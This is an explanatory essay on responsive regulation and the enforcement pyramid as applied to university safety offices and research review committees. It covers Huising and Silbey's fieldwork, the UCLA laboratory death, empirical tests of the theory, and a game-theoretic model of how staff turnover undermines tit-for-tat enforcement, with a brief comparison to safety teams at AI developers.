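# Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid inside research organizations

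## Safety offices and committees that oversee their own colleagues

Responsive regulation is a theory of how an authority should enforce rules. The authority starts with persuasion, escalates to sanctions if persuasion fails, and steps back down when cooperation returns. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the theory its best-known form in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which arranges enforcement measures in an enforcement pyramid, with mild, frequently used ones at the base and severe, rarely used ones at the top. They wrote mainly about state agencies and business firms, but a good deal of enforcement happens inside organizations, where some employees have the job of getting other employees to follow the rules.

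Suppose an inspector from a university's environmental health and safety (EHS) office, which inspects laboratories and advises researchers on hazards, finds people handling flammable chemicals without the required lab coats. The professor who runs the laboratory outranks her and brings in grant money that the university needs. She can explain the rule, warn the people at the bench, report the matter to someone more senior, or try to stop the work if she has the authority.

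*Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) describes a case at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in which safety staff got as far as a written report. University inspectors visited a chemistry professor's temporary laboratory on October 30, 2008, and six days later the chemical safety officer sent a list of 31 findings. About half concerned problems such as missing warning signs, absent first aid equipment, poorly tagged waste and packing material lying about. The list also included missing lab coats. Less than two months later, a 23-year-old technician in that laboratory, who was not wearing a coat, was fatally burned while using t-butyllithium, a chemical that ignites on contact with air.

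In December 2011 prosecutors brought felony charges against the professor and the university. They dropped the charges against the university in 2012, after it accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory. The professor's case was still pending when Huising and Silbey finished their manuscript. Nobody had established why the plunger came out of the technician's syringe, so a firmer inspector might not have prevented the accident. The charges concerned conditions that allegedly made the accident's consequences worse, and the university's own staff had already documented those conditions.

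### Who does what in a research university

The principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who leads a laboratory or study and answers for its conduct. PIs win the grants, choose the projects and supervise the students, technicians and postdoctoral researchers who do most of the bench work. However, PIs do not control everything they answer for. After a bad inspection report, a PI can order a first aid kit in a few minutes, but has to wait for the EHS office to supply waste tags and for the facilities department to repair a fume hood or an eyewash station. Huising and Silbey note that the UCLA laboratory was crowded because the professor had recently moved to the university and his permanent space was not ready.

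Much of the detailed evidence on safety offices comes from a team of ethnographers who followed safety staff and scientists at one elite private university in the eastern United States from 2001 to 2007. The university, which they call Eastern University, has more than 500 laboratories. Its environment, health and safety (EHS) office employed over fifty people: health physicists (who deal with radiation), biosafety officers, industrial hygienists, environmental managers and general safety staff.

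During those years Eastern also placed an EHS coordinator in each department, though some smaller departments shared one. Huising and Silbey, in *Governing the gap*, describe the coordinator's job as inspecting laboratories, evaluating their activities and persuading researchers to correct persistent problems. Below the coordinator, a student or technician in each laboratory acted as its safety representative and checked it weekly. The department head, one level above the coordinator, paid little attention unless there had been an accident or a run of violations. The levels above the department head were the dean, the provost and then the president.

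Some kinds of research need a committee's approval before they start. An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects, an institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews research on animals, and an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with recombinant genetic material and, at many universities, other biohazards. The principal investigator submits a written plan called a protocol, and the committee approves it, asks for changes or turns it down. The investigator's colleagues fill most of the seats, although federal rules for all three committees also require at least one member from outside the institution. The committees generally have firmer legal powers than an environmental health and safety (EHS) office.

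Safety staff can be involved in both advising scientists and deciding on their applications. At Eastern, laboratories needed an internal licence to use radioactive or biological materials. Huising (2015) found in *To Hive or to Hold?* that the safety specialists helped scientists through the application, while the chief specialist in each field chaired the committee that decided on it.

Behind each of these bodies stand outside agencies:

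| Body inside the university | What it oversees | Main agencies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| EHS office | Chemicals, waste, protective equipment, fire and general laboratory hazards | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA); Occupational Safety and Health Administration or a state counterpart; state and city inspectors |
| IRB | Research on human subjects | Office for Human Research Protections; Food and Drug Administration |
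| IACUC | Research on animals | Department of Agriculture; Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare at the National Institutes of Health |
| IBC | Recombinant genetic material and, often, other biohazards | National Institutes of Health |
| Radiation committee | Radioactive materials | Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state radiation agency |

These agencies have different powers. Some inspect and impose fines. The National Institutes of Health also funds a large share of American biomedical research, which gives universities another reason to listen to it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not impose penalties. Its *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* reconstructs a January 2010 accident in which a chemical detonated and a graduate student lost three fingers. The board's *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory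 Accident* (2011) attributes deficiencies in accountability and oversight to the principal investigators and the chemistry department, among others.

### Why laboratories are hard to govern

Huising and Silbey call academic laboratories "intractable governance sites", mainly because of the professional status of faculty, how opaque scientific work is to outsiders, and the loose link between policy and practice.

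Status matters because a university combines two kinds of organization. Professors govern themselves by committee and consent, while administrators work in a conventional hierarchy. Safety staff belong to the administrative side, where they have less prestige than the professors they must constrain. If they go over a professor's head, they still reach other faculty members. Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, points out that faculty are nominally at the bottom of the academic hierarchy but also fill its top posts, up to the president.

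A facilities coordinator who helped design Eastern's safety rules made the same point half in jest. He asked his colleagues to imagine a PI who answers every approach with "don't bother me". The safety representative goes to the coordinator, both go to the department head, and the department head goes to the department's EHS committee. The facilities coordinator called this committee all-powerful. Huising and Silbey heard irony in this, because its members were faculty who did not want to be bothered either.

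Universities also have a financial reason to avoid strict enforcement. Research brings a university its reputation and much of its income, and everyone involved knows it. The attorney in charge of making Eastern's new safety system work told Silbey, "We are not going to stop their research."

Scientific work is also hard for outsiders to judge, and would be even if the inspector outranked the professor. An outsider in a laboratory sees bottles, tubing and machines, and cannot easily tell a harmless habit from a dangerous one. When EPA inspectors came to Eastern, they found one model laboratory and another with uncapped chemical bottles, unlabeled waste and students working without protective clothing or safety glasses. Yet the second laboratory, as Silbey recounts, had produced no accidents, spills or emissions. The inspectors could not see what, if anything, kept the disorder from doing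 harm, and the university could not tell them.

Scientists know the properties of a material that matter to an experiment, but Huising and Silbey found that they pay less attention to its effects on health and the environment and are not always familiar with the regulations. So the person who understands the experiment and the person who understands the rule are usually different people, and each has some reason to think the other is overlooking something important.

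Organization theorists call this loose link between policy and practice "loose coupling", meaning that the parts of an organization respond to one another only weakly, so a rule adopted centrally may change little in how individual units work. The EPA's inspection of Eastern illustrates this. In five days the inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations of environmental law, all but one of which both the agency and the university considered minor. The agency was more concerned that practices varied from one laboratory to the next and that nobody could say who was responsible for what. The university settled without admitting liability and agreed to build, over five years, a management system for laboratory safety, with defined roles, procedures, inspections and records through which it would monitor and correct itself.

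Loose coupling also has benefits for universities, which Huising and Silbey list: units can adapt to local conditions, a breakdown in one unit does not damage the rest, and scientists decide for themselves how to work. Faculty valued this arrangement as academic freedom, while regulators thought it looked like mismanagement. Both descriptions seem fair, which is partly why tightening the rules is not an obvious remedy.

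Eastern's record does not show scientists doing as they please. Before the EPA arrived, the university had no history of toxic emissions, radioactive leaks or improper disposal of hazardous materials, and it had relatively few accidents. Silbey expected the scientists to resist the new system but found biologists and chemists deferring to it, each department in its own way. Eastern was a favorable case, however, with ample money and an administration that believed in environmental protection. A poorer or less willing university might do worse, though we cannot estimate by how much from one case study.

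Huising and Silbey expect most organizations to have groups of privileged employees who, like professors, are hard to govern. They give as examples executives, physicians and staff whose connections to clients or funders make them difficult to replace.

### How an internal office differs from a state agency

Since the 1980s, governments have handed much of the work of regulation to the organizations they regulate. Huising and Silbey trace this shift in *Accountability infrastructures* and quote a description of its result, that each regulated organization becomes "its own enforcement agency". They complain that studies of regulation often treat the organization as a single actor and don't look inside it. An internal compliance office is an odd sort of enforcement agency, because the organization employs it to keep its own members within the rules.

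A safety office gets its funding from the organization it polices. At Eastern this dependence was more direct, because academic departments transferred money to the central administration for the services of the radiation and biosafety specialists who inspected them. A state agency may well face political pressure over its budget, but the factory it inspects does not normally buy its services.

The people an inspector oversees may also outrank her, and they can complain to her manager. Huising shows that researchers' complaints about Eastern's biosafety officers set off a process in which the officers lost control over significant parts of their work. Unlike a lawyer and a client, neither side can end the relationship. The usual dependence of client on professional is also reversed, because researchers can often do without the safety officer's advice, while the officer needs them to follow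 it to show that the office is doing its job.

An internal safety office can see far more than any outside agency. Eastern's radiation staff read research plans before the work began, then inspected laboratories at least once every two weeks, testing for contamination and taking samples from floors and sinks. The EPA had five days for the whole campus and negotiated beforehand which laboratories it would visit. But internal offices don't always make full use of their access. The biosafety officers at the same university went into laboratories mainly for annual inspections and training.

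The widest gap is in formal penalties. A city building inspector once emptied a building at Eastern because equipment was blocking the corridors, and kept everyone out until he was satisfied. Scientists begged the EHS coordinators to make sure it did not happen again, since an unplanned interruption can ruin an experiment. The coordinators had no power to close a building themselves. Huising and Silbey describe them as trying to act like colleagues who taught and reminded, rather than officials who inspected and sanctioned. Under the new system, the academic hierarchy was entirely responsible for compliance, a university-wide committee held disciplinary power, and the EHS office assisted. Some internal officers elsewhere have legal powers of their own. For the rest, someone outside the organization often controls the most frightening sanction, and invoking it means exposing their own employer.

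Safety teams at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a related problem. A safety team tests new models for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behavior, helps design safeguards, and advises executives on whether a model is fit for release. It usually works under a safety framework, the developer's published policy linking levels of model capability or risk to required safeguards. Like the EHS inspector, the team's members are paid by the organization they check, and the colleagues they question may be more senior and closer to the source of revenue. But a university has hundreds of laboratories, each with its own head, whereas a developer concentrates on a few models, so a single objection can hold up much of the company's business. Safety researchers often have the same training as the people whose work they examine, which should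 make that work easier for them to understand. Executives can also give their staff orders that no provost could give a tenured professor, so a safety team's influence depends heavily on whether the executives agree with it.

In either setting, the person who finds the problem sees it up close but has limited power to make anyone fix it. When should a safety office or committee persuade, when should it sanction, and what must be in place for either to work?

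## The enforcement pyramid and the choice between persuasion and sanction

Most research on when to persuade and when to punish comes from watching state inspectors in places such as factories, mines and nursing homes. These inspectors usually have more formal power than a university safety office, but like that office, they see only a small part of what goes on and depend on people to follow the rules after the visit ends.

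### Two styles of enforcement

An inspector using the cooperative style treats a violation as a problem to fix. She explains the rule, offers advice, agrees on a date for the repair and comes back to check. An inspector using the deterrent style looks for violations and punishes them, so that the offender and everyone else will expect to lose more by breaking the rule than by following it. The sociologist Albert Reiss described the two styles in 1980 as "compliance" and "deterrence". *Enforcement concepts and styles* (van der Heijden and Batura, 2023) uses much the same division and adds a group for mixed strategies such as responsive regulation.

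Keith Hawkins's 1984 study of British water pollution inspectors shows the cooperative style in practice. Much of the inspectors' effort went into maintaining the impression that everyone has to comply eventually. Because courts imposed very small fines, the inspectors emphasized bad publicity and the humiliation of appearing in court more than the fines themselves. Citing Bridget Hutter's research, Parker (2021) says in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* that officials also help define what counts as compliance, case by case, as they monitor and enforce.

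*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) collects the arguments for persuasion and for punishment. Persuasion takes few resources, while a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Persuasion also works where technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite the rules. Friendly inspectors also learn more. During nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia, teams rarely finished without a useful tip from staff. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan warned in 1982 that firms that expect punishment teach one another how to fight inspectors and exploit loopholes, and that agencies respond by writing ever more specific rules.

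The case for deterrence starts from the fact that some firms obey the law only when it pays. A firm that expects nothing worse than another conversation can gain by stalling. Langbein and Kerwin showed in a 1985 model that holding out can be rational even when a firm would gain more from complying than it would spend, because bargaining delays the expense and may win concessions. When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most regulators favored cooperation and most scholars of regulation favored deterrence. The scholars suspected that industry had captured the regulators, who in turn thought the scholars had no idea how to get results.

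### How the pyramid works

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an authority needs both persuasion and sanction, and should choose between them based on how the regulated firm behaves. They offer the following enforcement pyramid as an example that might suit workplace safety, environmental or nursing home regulation. Other fields would need different measures.

| Measure, from the base up | What it mainly relies on |
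|---|---|
| Persuasion | The firm's sense of responsibility and respect for the law |
| Warning letter | The firm's knowledge that penalties may follow |
| Civil penalty | Financial self-interest |
| Criminal prosecution | Financial self-interest and fear for reputation |
| Plant shutdown or suspended licence | Incapacitation: the activity stops for a time |
| Revoked licence | Incapacitation: the activity stops for good |

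The authority starts at the base of the pyramid even with a firm it suspects of bad faith, and when it moves up, it uses only as much force as it needs to get compliance. Once the firm begins to cooperate, the authority forgives it and treats it as though its law-abiding side had been the real one all along. This is a form of tit-for-tat, a strategy in a repeated game in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

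Parker gives two reasons why trying persuasion before sanctions should help. A firm that calculates its interests does better by cooperating early than by resisting and facing increasingly heavy penalties. A sanction also seems more legitimate to a firm that cares about fairness if the authority tried talking first.

Incapacitation is at the top of the pyramid because some people respond to neither conscience nor penalties. Inspectors told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented government instructions so much that they lost their businesses rather than follow them. A fine would not have changed these owners' behaviour, but revoking a licence works regardless of the owner's motives.

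Ayres and Braithwaite also claim that a severe sanction makes the milder ones below it more effective, even if the authority hardly ever uses it. A firm that knows refusal can lead to the severe sanction has a reason to take the first friendly conversation seriously. An agency with greater powers can therefore be gentler, and they call such an agency a "benign big gun".

Their evidence for this claim is suggestive at best. Grabosky and Braithwaite had classified 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law, and found a cluster with enormous powers that they rarely or never used. The central bank could take over other banks, for example, and the broadcasting tribunal could revoke a station's licence. But the study could not measure how well any of these agencies achieved their goals. The threat may have worked so well that nobody needed to carry it out, or the agencies may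 have been too timid, or too close to the industry, to use their powers.

The threat of severe punishment is supposed to stay in the background. In one of Ayres and Braithwaite's examples, a boss gives an employee $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. The employee feels trusted, although both know that an employee who stole the money would be fired. If the boss mentions this, the employee no longer feels trusted. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did the opposite of what it should, imposing petty fines in most encounters with no big sanction behind them.

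A separate pyramid of regulatory strategies covers whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses this freedom, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the government approves them and enforces them if the firm fails to. The next step is ordinary government regulation with punishment at officials' discretion, and the last is regulation with automatic punishment. Trade associations therefore have a reason to discipline members whose conduct might bring stricter regulation on everyone. The EPA's settlement with Eastern University, under which the university built its own system of rules and inspections, comes close to enforced self-regulation.

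### Third parties and rewards

An inspector who works closely with the same firms for years may start to see things their way, or take bribes. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, in which a third party, such as a union or public interest group, watches both the regulator and the firm. The third party gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

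In a unionized workplace, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, ask questions at the closing meeting, and receive the report and later letters. If the inspector dropped a case without good reason, the representative could pursue it. Most Australian states had recently reformed their workplace safety laws along these lines. But a group without money or technical help cannot make much use of legal rights alone.

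The watchdog group may also need oversight. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, will compete for the seat and expose anyone who gets too comfortable in it. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, list critics' doubts that the group may turn into a shadow regulator, that people may dispute whom it represents, and that negotiations may become gridlocked. Ayres and Braithwaite called their case for tripartism purely theoretical and wanted people to try tripartism in practice. The outside members of university review committees are a weak version of such a watchdog, since they see applications and vote on them but cannot bring an enforcement action on their own.

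Braithwaite later added a pyramid of supports beside the pyramid of sanctions. He explains that regulators should find and expand strengths as well as find and fix problems. Leading firms raise their standards beyond what anyone has achieved before, and then help the laggards improve. Kolieb's *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward* also adds rewards to the model, redrawn as a "regulatory diamond".

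Another of Braithwaite's additions, the pyramid of networked escalation, may suit internal safety offices better. He proposed it because regulators in poor countries often lack the power to escalate against large corporations. In this pyramid, a weak regulator draws on the strengths of other organizations. For example, a safety office without the power to punish a professor may know a funder or an outside agency that has it.

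### The argument and its premises

The case for starting with persuasion and escalating only when it fails depends on four premises:

1. People and firms have mixed motives, and an inspector cannot reliably tell in advance which motive will win.
2. Punishing people who were willing to comply makes them resist.
3. People who are unwilling to comply take advantage of leniency.
4. Escalation sorts the willing from the unwilling, because the willing comply early and only the unwilling reach the severe sanctions.

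There is good evidence that motives are mixed. Braithwaite and his colleagues interviewed managers and watched inspections in several industries. Some nursing home owners they met ran fairly grim institutions but kept caring, at a loss, for residents who had run out of money. One administrator was caring, dictatorial and calculating at different times over three days. Executives may flatter themselves in interviews, though in some cases the fieldworkers checked what they said against the accounts of residents and inspectors.

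Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that their data do not show how common each kind of motive is. For numbers, they turn to Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey as long as the dishonest 5 percent faced a credible threat of punishment. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes this as an often-quoted aphorism from a memoir. His figures are not measurements, and there is no particular reason to expect the same proportions among scientists.

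To support the claim that punishment makes willing people resist, Ayres and Braithwaite cite more than 50 psychological studies in which rewards, surveillance or deadlines that people found controlling reduced their later motivation. Much of this research involved children and college students, so the findings may not apply to companies or laboratories. In their own interviews, which are more relevant, managers complained bitterly about inspectors who assumed the worst of them. The evidence seems stronger against treating people as cheats than against imposing a penalty they consider fair.

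People do not always exploit leniency. Ayres and Braithwaite found that nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted, because the law required the improvements or because the inspector had convinced the manager that residents would benefit. Langbein and Kerwin's stalling firm is therefore one type among several. It causes the most trouble when the authority will never deal with it again. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail with, for instance, a profit-seeking customs offender who passes through a foreign country once.

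The claim that escalation sorts people correctly is the most doubtful of the four. A firm may fail to comply because it is confused, short of money or badly run. It may also object to regulatory unreasonableness, which means enforcing a rule when doing so costs a lot and does little or nothing to serve the rule's purpose. All of these can look like defiance to an inspector. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend persuading incompetent managers to accept outside advice, but the inspector must first identify the incompetence correctly.

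Firms can misread inspectors, too. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), an evidence review on a regulation blog, warns that people who do not know the rules well are likely to experience escalation as threatening or even bullying. More communication does not guarantee more compliance. In *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, Gezelius (2019) hypothesizes that tit-for-tat is more likely to succeed where regulators have the institutional capacity to align the law and the community's morality. If he is right, escalating against people who think a rule is wrong may make them more certain that it is wrong.

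Braithwaite has since revised this part of the theory. As Baldwin and Black describe his later position, the authority still begins by negotiating, but then chooses its response according to the type of firm. Well-meaning firms get further discussion aimed at repairing harm, calculating firms get deterrence, and incompetent or irrational ones lose their licences. This approach is much harsher on incompetence than the 1992 book, and it depends even more on identifying the type of firm correctly. Baldwin and Black also note empirical work, including a 1994 nursing home study by Valerie Braithwaite, John Braithwaite, Diane Gibson and Toni Makkai, that casts doubt on whether firms' reasons for breaking rules fall into distinct types.

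### What the tests found

The nursing home research in the 1992 book describes in detail how inspectors and managers deal with each other, but it does not compare compliance in homes regulated through a pyramid with compliance in homes regulated some other way.

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), Nielsen and Parker tested the theory more directly. They studied how Australian firms perceived an enforcement agency's actions during an investigation, including how it responded to their own reactions. They distinguished a tit-for-tat version of the theory, in which the agency meets cooperation with leniency and resistance with sanctions, from a restorative justice version, which puts more weight on respectful discussion and repairing harm.

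Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that tit-for-tat enforcement was happening. Where it did happen, they found slight evidence that it changed firms' behavior but none that it changed their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that the restorative version affected attitudes, but none that it affected behavior. The pyramid is supposed to improve both. These results depend on what firms perceived, which may differ from what the agency intended. But firms' perceptions are reasonable to measure, because the theory only works if firms notice that the agency is responding to them.

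Parker and Nielsen also examined how businesses saw the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), whose chairman Allan Fels had divided opinion with his use of the media. They found that seeing the ACCC as a deterrent threat had some influence on how businesses managed compliance. Seeing it as both strong and fair improved their compliance management and their attitudes. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's picture of a powerful agency that behaves gently, but only a minority of businesses saw the ACCC as a responsive regulator.

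The broadest quantitative evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime deterrence. It sorted the studies into law, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and multiple treatments. Of the single treatments, only regulatory policy significantly deterred offending at the company level, and that result varied with the type of study and effect size. The paper's recommendations pointed to responsive regulation and to a strategy for deterring gang violence.

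Braithwaite's website lists this meta-analysis among publications that provide evidence that responsive regulation is effective. That claim seems too strong. Sorting studies into broad groups can show that some kinds of intervention work better than others, but it cannot show that starting gently and escalating works better than using the same measures in another order. Braithwaite's response, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), praises the review as diligent but notes that most of its tests had limits.

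Two years later, the reviewers themselves argued in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) that meta-analysis is problematic when researchers do not agree on what they are studying, drawing on data from a meta-analysis of corporate crime deterrence. The review by Schell-Busey and colleagues has a confidence level of "low" in an online evidence map kept by 3ie, an organization that promotes impact evaluation.

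According to recent reviews, basic questions in the field remain open. Ishwardat et al. (2024), in *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, examined empirical studies from several sectors and still repeated a 1998 remark that researchers probably know least about why firms comply with the law. Simpson and Van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, treat responsive regulation as a crucial theory and call for more research, including on firms' defensive compliance practices.

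### Problems in applying the pyramid

An authority can respond only to violations it knows about. Baldwin and Black studied this problem in 2005 through 50 interviews at Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. Fisheries enforcement was a hard case because boats moved around, landed their catch at many places along the coast and had many ways to avoid detection. Inspectors could check only a small proportion of them. The quota system relied on fishermen to report their own catches, and many under-reported. Nobody could tell whether enforcement was working, because the number of undetected violations was unknown.

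An agency that finds a violation may still not escalate, because it lacks money or political support or fears a backlash from business. Baldwin and Black cite an official report which found that fisheries inspectors sent written warnings only when the evidence was good enough for court, so one of the mildest measures in the pyramid required as much evidence as one of the most severe. Returning to persuasion after a prosecution can also be hard, because the prosecution may damage the relationship on which persuasion depends.

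Sometimes several agencies deal with the same firm. In Britain, responsibility for illegal waste dumping was split between a government department, local authorities and the police. The firm may not know whose demands matter most, so one inspector's careful signal can get lost among the others. A PI who hears separately from the safety office, a review committee and their own department may have the same trouble.

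Baldwin and Black call their alternative "really responsive regulation". An authority should respond to how well a firm complies, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, but it should also take account of:

- the firm's own ways of working and thinking
- the wider institutional setting, including other regulators
- the different ways in which its tools and strategies work, and whether they conflict
- its own performance
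- changes in any of these.

A regulator should do this in all its work, from detecting violations to assessing its own results. Doing so would make it less likely to assume that a well-designed pyramid works in practice. But the advice is demanding, and it gives an inspector much less help than the pyramid does in deciding what to do next. Baldwin and Black acknowledge the concern that their analysis may go too far for regulators with limited time and resources.

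#### Missing rungs

An office's escalation ladder, the sequence of measures it can actually use, may have large gaps. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or revoke a licence. Such an agency could take a television station off the air, but politicians and the public would not accept this for an ordinary offense. The station knows this, so the threat has little force. Ayres and Braithwaite compare the problem to juries that refuse to convict rapists when the penalty is death.

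Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offenses of increasing seriousness and only two penalties, which suit the third and fourth offenses. The penalties are too harsh for the two mildest offenses, so those go unpunished, and too light for the worst one, which may therefore be profitable. The remedy is to create more penalties of varying severity. Inspectors cannot create penalties themselves, and Baldwin and Black point out that legislators often fail to provide them.

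Under Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky's "smart regulation", pressure can come from a trade association or from within the company when the state has no suitable measure. Parker gives the example of a celebrity chef who underpays restaurant staff. A labor regulator may not have enough people to audit all his books, but employees and unions can expose him and ask banks, investors and customers to withdraw their support. These groups are hard to coordinate, and the regulator cannot easily get them to stop once the chef starts to cooperate.

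#### Fairness and politics

A firm that causes serious harm but cooperates may be treated more gently than one that commits a minor violation and argues about it. Karen Yeung objects that this sacrifices proportionality and consistency for compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite want legal limits on the maximum sanction and a right of appeal to independent courts, which protect a firm from excessive punishment but do little to prevent excessive leniency towards a cooperative offender. Written guidelines could narrow the inspector's discretion, but they would also remove some of the flexibility that makes the approach responsive.

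According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)*, Silbey (whose later research at Eastern University appears above) observed in 1984 that American regulators had moved from a flexible approach to a legalistic one because politicians and the public demanded more control over officials' discretion. If so, an agency that uses its discretion generously may lose it.

The pyramid has been popular despite the mixed evidence. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that practitioners liked it partly because it gave theoretical backing to the professional autonomy they wanted. He suggests that scholars liked having a practical way to improve regulation that fitted a prevailing tendency to take the politics out of regulating business. In his view, the literature reduced responsive regulation largely to the pyramid and neglected the questions about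 regulating capitalist economies that were central to the 1992 book.

Steve Tombs and David Whyte go further and argue that negotiating compliance inherently tends to depoliticize real conflicts between business and the public. Parker replies that the original theory included public interest groups and democratic debate for this reason. That is a better defense of the theory than of the agencies that adopted the pyramid but left those groups out. An internal compliance office could easily leave them out too, since a diagram of graded responses is much easier to adopt than an outside watchdog.

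### When the first violation may be irreversible

Starting with persuasion means accepting that some people will ignore the first request. Suppose a safety office oversees 100 laboratories and five ignore its first request, using Bowles's proportion of evaders for illustration. If the request is about waste labels, those five will have unlabeled bottles until the next visit, which is worth accepting to keep the goodwill of the other 95. If the request is about a procedure that could kill someone, a person could die before the next visit. The office relies on early refusals to show it where to escalate, but in that case it would learn of the refusal only after the fatal accident.

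Baldwin and Black think that gradual escalation may not be feasible for potentially catastrophic risks, and that an authority may need to go straight to the higher levels. They add that risk analysis may justify early intervention even for less serious risks. Harsher penalties alone would not solve the problem, because they might deter some people but would be imposed too late to protect anyone already hurt.

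One possible reply is that Braithwaite describes starting at the bottom of the pyramid as a presumption, which leaves room for exceptions. Kristina Murphy argues that persuasion should come first where possible because people comply more willingly with an authority they consider fair. That is a reason to be polite, but it doesn't justify letting dangerous work continue. An inspector can stop a procedure at once as a precaution, without accusing anyone of bad faith, and then discuss how to make it safe. This option is easy to overlook in the pyramid, which puts stopping an activity at the top, as the last response to the most stubborn offenders.

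Authorities can also intervene before an activity begins. Ayres and Braithwaite's benign big guns included drug regulators that could refuse to let a new product onto the market. University committees that review research protocols have similar power over work that has not started. But many laboratory hazards arise later, during ordinary work. The scientist whose work the inspector would have to stop is often the person best able to recognize which hazards need immediate action.

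## Repeated dealings, and what staff turnover does to the pyramid

An inspector who starts with persuasion has to come back to find out whether it worked, and a researcher who doubts that the inspector will return has less reason to listen. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) analyzes this dependence on future meetings as a repeated game between a firm and an agency. Ayres and Braithwaite used Scholz's game to help argue for their pyramid. With a small addition, the game also gives a rough estimate of how much staff turnover the pyramid can withstand.

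### The enforcement game

In each round, the regulated party either complies or evades. The enforcer either cooperates, inspecting lightly and overlooking trivial violations, or deters, inspecting closely and punishing what she finds. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. The regulated party receives one of four payoffs:

- T (temptation), if it evades and the enforcer is lenient
- R (reward), if it complies and the enforcer is lenient
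- P (punishment), if it evades and the enforcer is strict
- S (the sucker's payoff), if it complies and the enforcer is strict anyway.

The regulated party does best with T, followed by R, P and S. This order makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, the regulated party gains by evading, whatever the enforcer does, but both sides do better from mutual cooperation than from mutual conflict. The enforcer is similarly tempted to be strict with someone who is already complying.

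Scholz based his main example on two pollution cases in California. In one district, the agency let a manufacturer change its production process instead of installing the scrubber the rules required. The change cut emissions more than the scrubber would have and cost perhaps $2 million a year. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then bought the smallest legal scrubber and ran it as little as it could. That probably cost more than $3 million a year and removed less pollution. Scholz invented the other two outcomes. A firm that misled a lenient agency would spend $1 million, while a firm that developed its own method and then had to install the scrubber too would spend $4 million.

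Now suppose the enforcer plays tit-for-tat, and let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the regulated party gives to the next round compared with this one. A party that always complies receives R in every round, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A party that always evades receives T once and P from then on, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

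A cleverer party evades, complies during the strict round that follows, and evades again once the enforcer relaxes. It receives T and S in turn, worth (T + dS)/(1 − d²). Complying throughout is at least as good as this if

d ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit-for-tat can sustain compliance only if d is at least as large as both fractions. Scholz relies here on a proof by the political scientist Robert Axelrod that if neither of these ways of cheating beats steady compliance against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does.

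With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the fractions are 0.5 and 0.67, so the threshold is 0.67. A party that alternates is harder to deter than one that always evades. In a laboratory, the alternating party would be a group that tidies up after a bad inspection and relapses once the inspector is satisfied. A heavier penalty for persistent evasion (a lower P) would not help, because this group is always complying when the strict inspection comes. The enforcer would have to make evasion less profitable, compliance more rewarding, or the strict inspection more unpleasant even for people who have cleaned up.

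Scholz found that making compliance cheaper can lower the threshold substantially. In a second example, also with a threshold of 0.67, he let cooperative firms find cheaper ways to meet the agency's goals. A saving of 10 percent lowered the threshold to 0.23. When he instead had the agency extract more from cooperative firms, the threshold rose to 0.92. A safety office that sees high turnover among the people it regulates might therefore get more compliance by delivering waste tags promptly than by adding to its checklist.

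### Adding turnover

Scholz's weight on the future already includes the chance that there will be another round. He treated another round as almost certain for a firm and an agency, but an individual inspector and researcher may stop dealing with each other at any time. If q is the chance, in each round, that they do not meet again, the effective weight on the next round is d(1 − q). The table uses one round a year, d = 0.95 and the threshold of 0.67.

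| Yearly chance of parting (q) | Effective weight | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | About the limit |
| 0.35 | 0.62 | No |

The relationship between a researcher and an inspector ends when either one leaves. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that the relationship ends that year is 36 percent. Compliance fails at that rate, although it would survive at 20 percent, when only one of them might leave.

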